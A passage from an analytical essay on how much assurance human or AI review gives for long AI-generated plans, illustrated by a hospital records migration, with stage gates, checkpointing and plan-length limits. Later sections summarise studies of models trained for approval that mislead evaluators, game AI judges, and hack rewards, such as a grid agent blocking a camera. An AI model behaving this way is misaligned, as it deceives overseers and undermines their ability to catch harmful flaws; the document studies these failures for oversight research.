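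The hospital could copy this by setting aside a record with an impossible date rather than correcting the date automatically. But the researchers only had to make one more request when they rejected an answer, whereas a clerk has to read each record the hospital sets aside. If a check wrongly sets aside one visit in a thousand, loading three million visits gives the clerk 3,000 false alarms.

### Steps with a compensating action

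Databases normally make a group of related changes all together or not at all. Some groups take so long to finish that they hold up other work. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a group into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or *compensating actions* make up for the part that ran.

In the hospital's plan, the planner would write a compensating action next to each step. For step 118, that action could remove every weight the step loaded, using a list the step keeps as it runs. If step 121 failed, staff would reverse steps 120, 119 and 118 in that order.

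*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes compensating actions that range from restoring the earlier state to remedies designed for one application. Removing the wrong weights restores the record, but if a doctor has already used one of them to prescribe a dose, someone also has to find the child and check for an overdose.

A compensating action starts only if someone or something detects the flaw. Step 118 would run without an error message, so a compensating action alone would not reduce the damage.

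t = chance of noticing in time × chance that the compensation works

If the hospital notices 90% of flaws in time and its compensating actions work 90% of the time, it recovers from 81% of flaws (t). If it notices only 30% in time, t is 27% and assurance is 86%. The hospital should therefore pair compensating actions with checks, and may also want to stop and inspect results along the way.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the compensation is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions and can itself fail. An error message also doesn't prove that the original action failed. If the connection drops while the hospital is sending prescriptions to a pharmacy, the pharmacy may already have them, and sending them again could give patients a double supply. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime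 Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several AI agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

Some systems let an AI model choose the compensating action when it is needed. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find both the action and its inputs, because the model may make them up. I would have the planner write the compensating actions in advance so that the reviewer can check them too. Many agent systems may have no compensating actions at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, found rollback mechanisms in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

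### Actions that nobody can undo

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) gives the example of a user who loses a deposit that no compensating action can return. It argues that the system should ask the user to decide on such a step, and that making most steps very easy to undo changes how people and agents treat the steps that can't be undone. If they become less careful with those steps, a plan full of compensating actions could increase the risk from its few irreversible ones.

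The hospital can sometimes make an irreversible step reversible. For example, it could keep the old system read-only for three months before erasing it, rather than erasing it on the night of the move. Other steps, such as giving a patient a dose, can't be undone. The hospital can put such a step as late as possible, after the checks most likely to reveal a problem, and give it the extra review time that critical steps get.

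### When safeguards add more risk than they remove

Safeguards are also steps, and they can have flaws. Suppose the hospital adds 60 steps to achieve its t of 80%, and nothing protects against flaws in those 60. The average number of harmful flaws is then:

200 × 0.0002 + 60 × 0.001 = 0.10

Assurance is about 90%, not 96%. With 160 added steps, it would fall back to 82%, and the hospital would gain no assurance from the extra work.

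This calculation is pessimistic, because a flaw in a safeguard often just stops the safeguard from working. But some flawed safeguards cause damage. A compensating action for step 118 that removes the weights of all children, not only those the step loaded, would delete correct data. Safeguards that change data therefore need the same review as any other step. A check that only reads data and raises an alarm is less risky, so it is usually the better first choice.

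### Estimating how much a plan absorbs

AI agents recover from many of their own errors. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used an AI model to search 1,828 records of agent teams at work for errors that didn't decide the outcome by themselves. At least one such error appeared in 54% of successful runs. Outside trivial cases, the agents corrected or worked around 72% of the errors and carried the other 28% forward.

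The hospital can't use 72% as its t, because the study left out the errors that decided the outcome, which are the ones a plan most needs to absorb. Some of the errors it included weren't harmless either. The researchers went back to such errors in failed runs, corrected them and let the agents continue. In four of seven set-ups, the share of failed runs rescued was 23 to 46 percentage points higher than when the agents continued without a correction.

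In more than half of the non-trivial cases, the agent that made the error also fixed it or found another way. People carrying out a fixed plan can't adapt like this unless they have permission to depart from it, so the hospital has to build safeguards into the plan.

To estimate its own t, the hospital could plant flaws in a trial run on copied records and count how many do no harm. If 16 of 20 are harmless, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 94%. Across that interval, assurance could range from 92% to 99%. As with reviewers, testing with flaws that are easy to think of will probably make the safeguards look better than they are.

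### If this step is wrong, what stops it?

For each step, a reviewer can ask, "If this is wrong, what would stop it from causing harm?" She should name a particular safeguard and check that it would work against a likely flaw in the step, would act before the harm, and doesn't depend on the same information as the step. "Someone would notice" is not an answer unless she can say who would notice and how.

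| Step | What stops it? | Is this enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Load past visits after registrations (step 64) | The step sets aside visits with unknown patient numbers | Not if a visit has another patient's number |
| Copy children's weights (step 118) | The new system compares weight with age | Yes, if a trial with pounds entered as kilograms triggers it |
| Close open laboratory orders | A program compares the number of orders before and after the move | Yes, if it uses Friday's count |
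| Erase the old system | Nothing | No, so keep the system read-only first |

If the reviewer finds an effective safeguard for 160 of the 200 steps, and every step is equally likely to have a flaw, the plan carries about the same risk as a 40-step plan with no safeguards. She should spend her remaining time on the 40 steps without one, starting with the irreversible ones.

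## Reviewing in stages while the plan is carried out

Until now, the hospital's reviewer has approved all 200 steps before anyone starts work. She could instead approve the first 20, let staff carry them out, and inspect the results before approving the next 20. Each point where work stops for this inspection and approval is called a *stage gate*.

A gate after step 120 would give the hospital a good chance of catching the flaw in step 118. A clerk who opened a few babies' records would find a two-month-old who apparently weighs 11 kilograms. Staff could then correct the step, delete the weights before a doctor relied on them, and rerun it. But suppose another step in the same stage matches the code for a rare allergy to the wrong drug. The clerk probably won't open one of the few affected records, and the flaw may stay hidden until a doctor prescribes the drug months later.

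### What a gate resets

A gate removes the risk from visible flaws that staff can still undo, but not from *latent* flaws, which haven't shown yet. The risk from latent flaws keeps adding up from stage to stage.

Let g be the share of undetected flaws that the gates reveal in time for staff to repair them without harm. As in the previous section, assurance means the chance that no flaw does harm. With ten stages of 20 steps, a final inspection after step 200, and g = 50%:

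assurance = (1 − qm(1 − g))^n = 0.9995^200 ≈ 90%

Without gates, the figure is 82%. A g of 50% is harder to reach than it sounds, because a flaw has to become visible, someone has to notice it, and staff have to be able to undo it. If each has an 80% chance, g is about 51%.

If g were 100%, the length of the plan wouldn't matter, because no undetected problems would carry over from one stage to the next. If g is lower, the plan's length is still limited, but gates raise the limit to the old one divided by 1 − g. At g = 50%, the limit for 90% assurance doubles from 105 steps to 210.

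Suppose the hospital finds no flaws at the first five gates. There is still about a 5% chance that the first 100 steps contain a latent flaw, down from 10% without the gates. By the end of the plan, the chance of a latent flaw is back up to 10%. A manager who treats each clean gate as proof that all earlier steps are sound will therefore be too confident by stage ten.

The hospital can also use the gates to check the rates it assumed. If those rates are right, the first five gates should reveal 0.05 flaws on average. If they reveal three, the planner or the reviewer is probably much worse than the hospital assumed, and with a g of 50%, about three more flaws are still hidden. The hospital should then stop and review the whole plan again.

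The formula leaves out two other benefits of reviewing in stages. First, a gate can expose faults between steps, such as the one that loses the open laboratory orders. Someone who inspected the orders on Saturday night would find none left to copy. Second, the reviewer sees real results before she approves the next stage. Han and colleagues found that AI reviewers judged later actions much less reliably without such results. If seeing them halved the reviewer's miss rate after the first stage, assurance would rise from 90% to 95%.

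### When the plan becomes irreversible

A gate can't help much once staff can no longer undo what they've done. In the hospital's plan, that point might come when the wards start using the new records to treat patients. The table assumes that staff can undo everything up to a certain step and nothing after it, and that there is a gate at that point.

| Last step that staff can undo | g = 25% | g = 50% | g = 75% | g = 90% |
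|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 86% |
| 100 | 84% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| 150 | 85% | 88% | 92% | 94% |
| 200 | 86% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

If the plan becomes irreversible after step 50, even excellent inspection barely improves on the original 82%. Keeping the plan reversible until the end, rather than only until step 100, helps about as much as raising g from 50% to 90%. It may be easier too, for example if the hospital can keep the old system ready for use a little longer.

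### Young's checkpoint formula

Operators of large computers have a similar problem. A long calculation may crash, so the computer periodically saves its state as a checkpoint and restarts from there after a failure. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work. J. W. Young published a formula for the best interval between checkpoints in 1974, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation.

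Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the average time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints. Between two failures, the computer saves M/T times, which costs C × M/T. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so the computer also has to repeat T/2 of work. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal:

T = √(2CM)

If a computer fails once an hour and takes one second to save, the best interval between saves is about 1.4 minutes. If saving takes 30 seconds, the best interval is 7.7 minutes.

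For the hospital, we can measure time in steps and assume that a gate takes as long as carrying out four steps. With a g of 50%, the gates find a flaw about once every 2,000 steps, so the formula gives a best interval of √(2 × 4 × 2,000), or about 126 steps. At that interval, the whole plan would have only one or two gates.

The hospital might still want ten gates, because Young's formula minimises lost time without accounting for harm. If undoing a step that staff had built on a flaw were h times as burdensome as carrying it out, the best interval would shrink by a factor of √h. Gates every 20 steps would be right if h were 40. That value is plausible for steps that affect patients' treatment, but probably not for loading a list of clinic names.

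The formula gives a very different answer for an unreliable AI agent that nobody has reviewed in advance. If the agent gets one step in ten wrong and a check takes as long as one step, the best interval between checks is about 4.5 steps. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that checks are very short compared with the time between failures.

### Errors that show late

Young's formula also assumes failures are detected immediately. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies errors that corrupt data without stopping the computer. By the time such an error is detected, the latest checkpoint may already contain the corrupted data, so the operator has to keep several checkpoints and go back to one from before the error.

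If the error shows too late, no clean checkpoint remains and the calculation has to start again. Suppose a flaw in the hospital's plan takes two stages to show on average, and the delay follows an exponential distribution. If the hospital keeps copies of its data from the last three gates, the chance that none of them is clean is at most 37% under Aupy and colleagues' formula. The maximum falls to 14% with five copies and about 1% with ten. Even a clean copy is less useful once the wards are using the new system, because restoring it would erase everything doctors and nurses had entered since.

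The two papers disagree about whether to adjust the interval when errors are detected late. Aupy and colleagues prove that a delay in detection doesn't change the best interval if the operator can keep every checkpoint and knows when the error happened, because the delay adds the same loss to each error however often the computer saves. Saxena and colleagues recommend an interval slightly longer than the delay. But their formula leaves out the loss from the delay once the interval exceeds it, although the work done between the error and its detection is still lost. Aupy and colleagues' result therefore seems more convincing.

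Aupy and colleagues' own remedy is to verify the data just before saving a checkpoint, so that the saved copy is always good. The hospital should likewise inspect its records before it backs them up at a gate. The copy would be certain to be good only if the inspection caught every flaw, and an inspection can miss latent ones.

Going back to a checkpoint also repeats work that the error didn't affect. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) describes systems that restart only the tasks that need it, and leaves open whether Young's formula is accurate for them. If the hospital records which steps depend on which, it can correct the children's weights without reloading their past visits. Finding an error late then wastes less time, so the gates can be further apart.

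### Replanning after every step

Engineers who control chemical plants often go further than stage gates and have a computer make a new plan after every action. In *model predictive control*, the computer uses a model of the plant to plan a series of adjustments, such as valve settings for the next hour. It makes only the first adjustment, measures the resulting temperatures and pressures, and plans again. Errors in the model do limited damage because each new plan starts from the latest measurements.

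This works well because sensors detect most errors quickly and the next adjustment can correct them. It would work badly for an error that no measurement shows, such as the wrong allergy code, or one that no later step can correct, such as erasing the old system.

Replanning also creates new steps to review. If the planner rewrote the rest of the hospital's plan after every step and the reviewer read each new version in full, she would have to judge 20,100 steps. If the planner produced a new version only at each of the ten stages, she would judge 1,100. If she read only the next stage each time, she would judge 200, but she could approve a step without seeing how it would affect later ones. A sensible compromise is to review the whole plan once, then recheck the next stage and any steps that have changed.

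### The nonuniformity principle

Suppose the hospital can run only three gates and has to decide where to put them. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, argue that reviews should be close together early in a task and further apart later. They consider an AI agent that builds something, such as a report, in stages for a person whose wishes it only partly knows. At each review, the person comments on everything so far and the agent revises it.

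Their proof rests on five assumptions:

1. What the person wants from later parts doesn't depend on the agent's unreviewed drafts.
2. The expected error in a part depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review.
3. A review reduces the error in the parts it covers by a fixed proportion.
4. The error grows with every stage since the last review.
5. Each review costs more than the one before, because the person has more to read.

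Under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews should never get shorter. In one of Luo and Ding's examples, with ten stages and three reviews, the best times are after stages 1, 4 and 9. In the hospital's plan, that would mean reviews after steps 20, 80 and 180. If the cost of reviewing rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the beginning.

The result depends heavily on the fifth assumption. Luo and Ding also prove that when reviewing takes almost no time, the gaps should be equal or differ by at most one stage. So if the hospital's reviewer checks only the latest stage at each gate, and each check takes about the same time, she has no reason, on their argument, to put the gates closer together early on.

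Two experiments tested the principle with ten stages and up to three reviews. In the first, an AI model wrote the section on earlier research for 40 conference papers, given only each paper's title and abstract. In the second, it built ten web pages. AI models played the human reviewer, who knew what the result should look like, and also scored the finished work from 1 to 10. Reviewing effort was the amount of text the reviewer read in the first experiment and the sum of the reviewed stages' numbers in the second.

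| Reviews after stages | Papers: score | Papers: cost | Web pages: score | Web pages: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Every review schedule was clearly better than no review, but the evidence for widening the gaps between reviews is weak. With the papers, the five schedules' scores differ by no more than 0.2, and each score has a standard error of 0.12 to 0.18. With the web pages, the schedule with nearly equal gaps (reviews at stages 2, 5 and 8) scored higher than one of the two schedules with widening gaps and almost as high as the other. The nearly equal schedule also satisfies the principle, because its gaps of two, three and three stages never shrink. Only the schedule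 with all its reviews near the end violates the principle, so the experiments mainly show that late reviews use more resources and, for web pages, help less.

### Why a late irreversible step reverses the advice

Luo and Ding's model lets the agent revise any earlier part at any review, so it has no irreversible steps. Suppose the hospital follows their example and puts its gates after steps 20, 80 and 180, but the wards switch to the new records at step 150. Steps 81 to 149 then get no inspection before the switch. With a g of 50%, assurance is 85%, and moving the third gate to just before the switch raises it to 88%.

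A single gate just before the switch would also give 88%, as long as early flaws remained as easy to see and undo as they were at first. Earlier gates mainly save work by stopping staff from building on a flaw. The last gate before the point of no return is the most important for preventing harm, and by then flaws have also had more time to show.

Plans often have several irreversible steps near the end. If the hospital switches its wards to the new system at step 150, stops sending results to the old one at 180, cancels the old system's licence at 190 and erases that system at 200, it should have a gate before each of these steps. The first gap is then 149 steps and the next three are 30, 10 and 10, which is the opposite of the spacing recommended under the nonuniformity principle.

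### People who check an AI agent midway

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) is the most direct test of intermediate checks with people. The researchers first watched eight people use three AI agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When something was wrong, participants typically went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

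Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time. They tested it with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the model assumed the agent got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. Each person did every kind of task once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end, plus one extra run without an error.

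Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. An early error leaves more work to redo, which is a better reason for early checks than the growing effort of review.

This study casts some doubt on the idea that later checks take more effort. The average check took 38% less time when people checked midway, because they considered only the latest steps instead of the agent's whole history. But when Zhou and colleagues made later checks take more effort in a simulation, their model spaced them further apart towards the end, as Luo and Ding's theory predicts. Whether the hospital should also space out its later checks depends on whether its reviewers have to reread everything each time.

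The experiment shows that intermediate checks save time, but gives little evidence that they help people catch more errors. Most participants (81%) thought the checks reduced errors, but this is only their impression. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 tasks. In three of those, they noticed an unexpected result but thought the agent would correct itself later.

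The model also treats every earlier step as correct once the user has approved the current state. That may be reasonable for a shopping basket, where a wrong item is visible. In the hospital's plan, the model would treat the wrong allergy code as correct if the reviewer found no problem at the gate after step 120.

In real work, people often seem to step in while an agent is running. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over the previous six months people intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

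This makes it doubtful that the agents could have completed most of these tasks from a single approval at the start. But an intervention doesn't necessarily correct an error, since a researcher may have answered a question or changed her mind. The figure also covers only successes, so it doesn't measure how often people failed to step in when they should have.

### What gates cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. If each of the nine pauses between stages lasts half a day, the move takes four and a half days longer. Meanwhile, some records are in the old system and some in the new one, and a nurse may look in the wrong place. Holy Spirit Hospital, which switched systems at midnight on a weekend, could hardly have stopped nine times. A hospital in that position can put most of its gates in trial runs on copied records and one just before the wards change over.

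Another drawback is that people are under pressure to continue once work has begun. By stage seven, the hospital has trained its staff and told its patients, and a manager who sees a few odd weights may decide to fix them afterwards. If managers leave half of the problems found at the gates unrepaired, g falls from 50% to 25% and assurance from 90% to 86%. The hospital can reduce this pressure by writing down before the first stage what would make it stop, and by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the deadline.

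Approving the first stage can also commit the hospital to the rest. Suppose one of the first 20 steps cancels the support contract for the old system, effective in six weeks. A reviewer who approves that stage has in effect approved the whole move, although she has judged only a tenth of it. Before approving any stage, she should ask how much harm it would do to stop at the next gate. If it would do too much, the planner should move the commitment to a later stage, or the reviewer should first check everything that depends on it.

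## Setting a maximum plan length

The hospital can now work out the longest plan its review can support. The earlier limit of 105 steps for 90% assurance assumed a single reviewer and counted every undetected flaw as a failure. A second reviewer, safeguards and stage gates all raise the limit, but each adds a number to the calculation that the hospital knows only roughly. The hospital can therefore give the limit only as a range, and for some planners nobody can give a range.

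### A procedure for finding the limit

1. Choose a target, A, from what is at stake. If a harmful flaw would cost the hospital four times what a successful move is worth, going ahead breaks even at 80% assurance, so a target of 90% leaves some margin.
2. Estimate the flaw rate, q, from the same planner's earlier plans, and the miss rate, m, from planted flaws. Write down a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each, as well as a middle one.
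3. If two reviewers check every step, replace m with their joint miss rate, which depends on the correlation between their misses, φ.
4. Estimate t, the share of undetected flaws that the plan absorbs, and g, the share of the remaining flaws that the gates reveal in time. A check that runs during a step and again at the next gate should count only once.
5. Calculate the harmful residual flaw rate, r, and then the limit.
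6. Repeat the calculation with the other values and report a range.

r = q × [m² + φm(1 − m)] × (1 − t) × (1 − g)

length limit = ln A / ln(1 − r)

The formula still leaves out faults between steps, so the true limit is probably lower.

### The 200-step plan with three sets of inputs

The table shows the maximum plan length for 90% assurance when two reviewers with equal miss rates check the hospital's plan. It gives this limit for pessimistic, middle and optimistic inputs.

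| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate (q) | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Each reviewer's miss rate (m) | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation between their misses (φ) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Undetected flaws absorbed (t) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Remaining flaws revealed at gates (g) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Harmful residual flaw rate (r) | 0.31% | 0.016% | 0.0006% |
| Length limit | 33 steps | 654 steps | 17,560 steps |
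| Assurance for 200 steps | 54% | 97% | 99.9% |

No single input looks unreasonable, but the highest limit is more than 500 times the lowest. A hospital that reported only the middle column would hide most of its uncertainty about the limit.

To see which input matters most, we can change one at a time and keep the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Limit with pessimistic value | Limit with optimistic value |
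|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate | 327 | 1,308 |
| Miss rate | 172 | 1,400 |
| Correlation | 470 | 1,075 |
| Share absorbed | 408 | 1,635 |
| Share revealed at gates | 508 | 916 |

The miss rate changes the limit most, by a factor of about eight, partly because its range is so wide. It is also the only input whose pessimistic value alone brings the limit below 200 steps. The hospital should therefore start by measuring its reviewers' miss rate.

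The target affects the limit even more than the miss rate does. Raising the target from 90% to 99% cuts the middle limit from 654 steps to 62. The hospital chooses the target, and it should do so before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick one the plan already meets.

### Reporting a range

If the errors in the five estimates are unrelated, all five are unlikely to be pessimistic at once. If the hospital is 90% confident in each input's range, it can combine the ranges roughly as follows. For each input, it divides 654 by the limit calculated with that input's pessimistic value and takes the natural logarithm. It squares the five logarithms, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives about 1.63. Since e^1.63 is about 5.1, the low end of the combined range is 654 / 5.1, or about 130 steps. The same calculation with the optimistic values gives a high end of about 2,900.

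The plan's 200 steps fall inside this range, so the hospital can't yet be confident of 90% assurance. If it then tests its reviewers with 100 planted flaws and each reviewer misses 10, the estimated miss rate is between about 5% and 18%. The low end of the range for the maximum plan length then rises to about 205 steps, so the plan just fits.

This calculation overestimates the maximum length if the errors have a common cause. For example, planted flaws that are too easy to spot would make the reviewers, the safeguards and the gates all look better than they are, and the true limit could be much closer to 33 steps. I would report the limit as "about 130 to 2,900 steps, but possibly as few as 33 if our test flaws were too easy to spot".

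### When nobody can estimate the flaw rate

Suppose an AI planner writes plans that the hospital's reviewers can't fully follow, and in past reviews they found nine real flaws per 1,000 steps. That result fits a flaw rate of 1% with a miss rate of 10% as well as it fits a flaw rate of 10% with a miss rate of 91%. With one reviewer and no safeguards, the limit for 90% assurance is 105 steps in the first case and one step in the second.

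The hospital can't tell these cases apart by planting flaws or comparing two reviewers, because both methods cover only flaws that people can recognise. Without other information, it can't turn approvals into a probability, however many it collects.

The hospital could get that information from the results of earlier plans. If 29 similar plans had run without harm, it could be 95% confident that at least 90% of such plans are harmless. The hospital wouldn't need to know the miss rate, but it would need 29 plans from the same planner and enough time for latent flaws to show. Few hospitals move their records that often, and an AI company may replace the planner before the hospital has enough results.

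### When the planner learns what wins approval

The calculation can also fail if training has made the planner better at getting approval. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 of every 100 flaws, including five in a blind spot where she never notices anything wrong. Training then teaches the planner to avoid nine-tenths of the other 95. This raises assurance for the 200-step plan from 82% to 90%. But blind-spot flaws now make up a much larger share of the total, so the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 38%. If the hospital still used 10%, it would overestimate assurance at 97%.

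The outcome is worse if some flaws themselves help a plan win approval. A plan that leaves out a slow but necessary check may look simpler than a sound one. Such a flaw doesn't arise by chance at every step, and a planner that benefits from it could include it in a plan of any length. If a share s of plans contains one and the reviewer always misses it:

assurance = (1 − s) × (1 − qm)^n

With s at 20%, assurance is 79% for 10 steps and 65% for 200. Even a one-step plan cannot reach 90%, so there is no length limit to calculate. Shortening the plan reduces only the ordinary flaws.

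In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that training for approval makes errors harder to catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one model to predict people's ratings, then trains another to earn high predicted ratings. The researchers used this method on models that answered questions about long passages. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, a check similar to the one people had used in a pilot study.

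Then 35 people judged answers, with up to three minutes for each, and 10 students judged programs, with up to ten minutes for each. The last column below shows the evaluators' miss rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Evaluators' overall error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
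| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models became barely more accurate, if at all. The evaluators spent as long on the trained model's answers as before, and slightly longer on its programs, so the rise wasn't due to laziness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, so the cause seems to be the flawed reward rather than training in general.

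If the hospital reviewer's miss rate rose from the first programming rate to the second, the limit for 90% assurance would fall from 35 steps to 21. The models were small, though, and the evaluators had limited time. People with more time or better tools might miss fewer errors.

### What later studies have found

Most of the later evidence comes from experiments that train models against AI judges, which are cheaper to run. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Across three model sizes, the judge's miss rate on wrong answers rose from 44–65% to around 90%. At the highest of the three final miss rates, 93%, the hospital's plan would have 15% assurance, compared with 13% without any review.

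A better judge seems to slow this down without preventing it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against several judges in 12 pairings. The strongest judge approved 16% to 22% of wrong answers at first and about half late in training. The other judges ended up approving 76% to 99%. In one answer that the strongest judge accepted, every line was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

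No pairing raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger of the two trained models improved by about five points. The smaller one didn't clearly improve under either reward, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judge.

Wang's results cast some doubt on whether being more capable than the planner is enough to make a judge reliable. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger capability advantage became unreliable at a shorter plan length. But twelve pairings are too few to settle the question, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

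*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested judges that reason before they answer. Models trained with these judges learned to produce misleading outputs, which scored well even when a separate, stronger judge graded them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an AI agent's score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after it picked up wording that the judge favoured, without any real gain in precision. The researchers also tried to fix a judge by rewriting its instructions, but this failed.

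Checking smaller pieces doesn't necessarily remove the problem. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one known failure of training on step scores is reasoning in which every step looks plausible but the whole is invalid. If an AI planner has been trained on approval, the hospital should measure how often its reviewers miss that planner's mistakes, because an older figure may be far too low.

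### The case for rewarding approved steps

Some researchers nevertheless think that approval of each step is the safest thing to train on, partly because systems can game measures of outcomes. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives the same reason. Ought would train an AI business adviser, for example, to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools, rather than decisions that turned out to be profitable. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also claims a safety benefit, because the training directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

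Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) made this idea more precise in *MONA*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for the rewards that follow it, so an AI system can learn to take an early step that sets up a later one. Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a step gets no credit for later rewards.

ordinary training: value of a step = reward now + expected later rewards

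MONA: value of a step = reward now + overseer's approval

The approval reflects how useful the step looks for the rest of the job, before anyone sees its results. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The overseer doesn't have to detect the strategy, because training no longer rewards the first step for making the second one succeed.

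The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings.

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward covered whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, so its code scored well on them and badly on hidden ones. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on the hidden tests.
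- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary. Nationality predicted the right decision every time in the invented data, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly because nationality still influenced its decisions, though a monitor rarely objected to the summaries. With MONA, it scored about 70% and changing the nationality made no difference.
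- In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

The approval has to stay independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what a fixed copy of the model did next with each loan summary, nationality influenced the decisions again. The hospital should inspect results at its stage gates to protect patients, but it would lose MONA's protection if it also used those results to train its planner.

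In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they assume that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and that misbehaviour within a single step is usually less dangerous. They offer no guarantees, since each step towards a disaster might look like the best one at the time. MONA also doesn't address single steps that look better than they are. The paper therefore advises making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm. It doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, because it can reduce performance and the researchers think people can still detect and fix most misbehaviour.

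### Byrnes's objections

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that this kind of training solves the narrow problem of rewarding an AI system for harmful actions in the world that nobody noticed. The system would still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but Byrnes agrees that this is much less dangerous than learning to seize power.

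Byrnes's strongest objection is that such a system might be unable to do anything important. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its bolts. An overseer who hasn't followed the design can't tell whether this is a brilliant question or a waste of time. Because the AI seeks only her approval, she has to be able to pick the useful step out of perhaps a thousand that look similar, not just confirm a good one when she sees it. Byrnes thinks she might have to redo much of the project herself to do that.

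Requests for information are particularly hard to review. If the AI proposes buying a $225 safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, the overseer can check whether she would be unsure, but not whether the AI is. She would also reject good steps that she can't understand. Both sides cite move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be excellent.

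Byrnes also thinks that a capable system could develop long-term goals of its own even if training rewards only the next step. Those goals might help it predict what the overseer wants, so training would reinforce them until the system met a situation where its goals no longer matched what the overseer wants. He warns that his argument assumes AI that learns somewhat as a brain does and may not apply to language models. He also worries that there are good answers to his objections.

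The two sides disagree most about how much the reviewer has to understand. Farquhar and colleagues assume she can judge whether a step looks useful without being able to write the plan herself. In the grid world, even noisy approval could work if the agent was also trained to look a few steps ahead. Byrnes assumes that judging a step in a difficult project takes nearly as much knowledge as doing the project.

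The experiments can't settle this, because people understand those tasks completely and the language models took only two steps in each. A 2026 reproduction of the grid world, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives Byrnes's worry slight support. With approval from a trained model, the agent never cheated, but it did what the researchers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and the agent may have done poorly only because it needed more training.

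I find the case for step approval fairly convincing for the hospital, because a pharmacist who has read the whole plan can judge most of its steps. Byrnes's objection is stronger for a plan to develop a new drug. But MONA is a way of training a planner, and approving a finished plan one step at a time doesn't undo what a planner trained without MONA has already learned. The hospital should therefore ask how its AI planner was trained.

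### Steps that a machine can check

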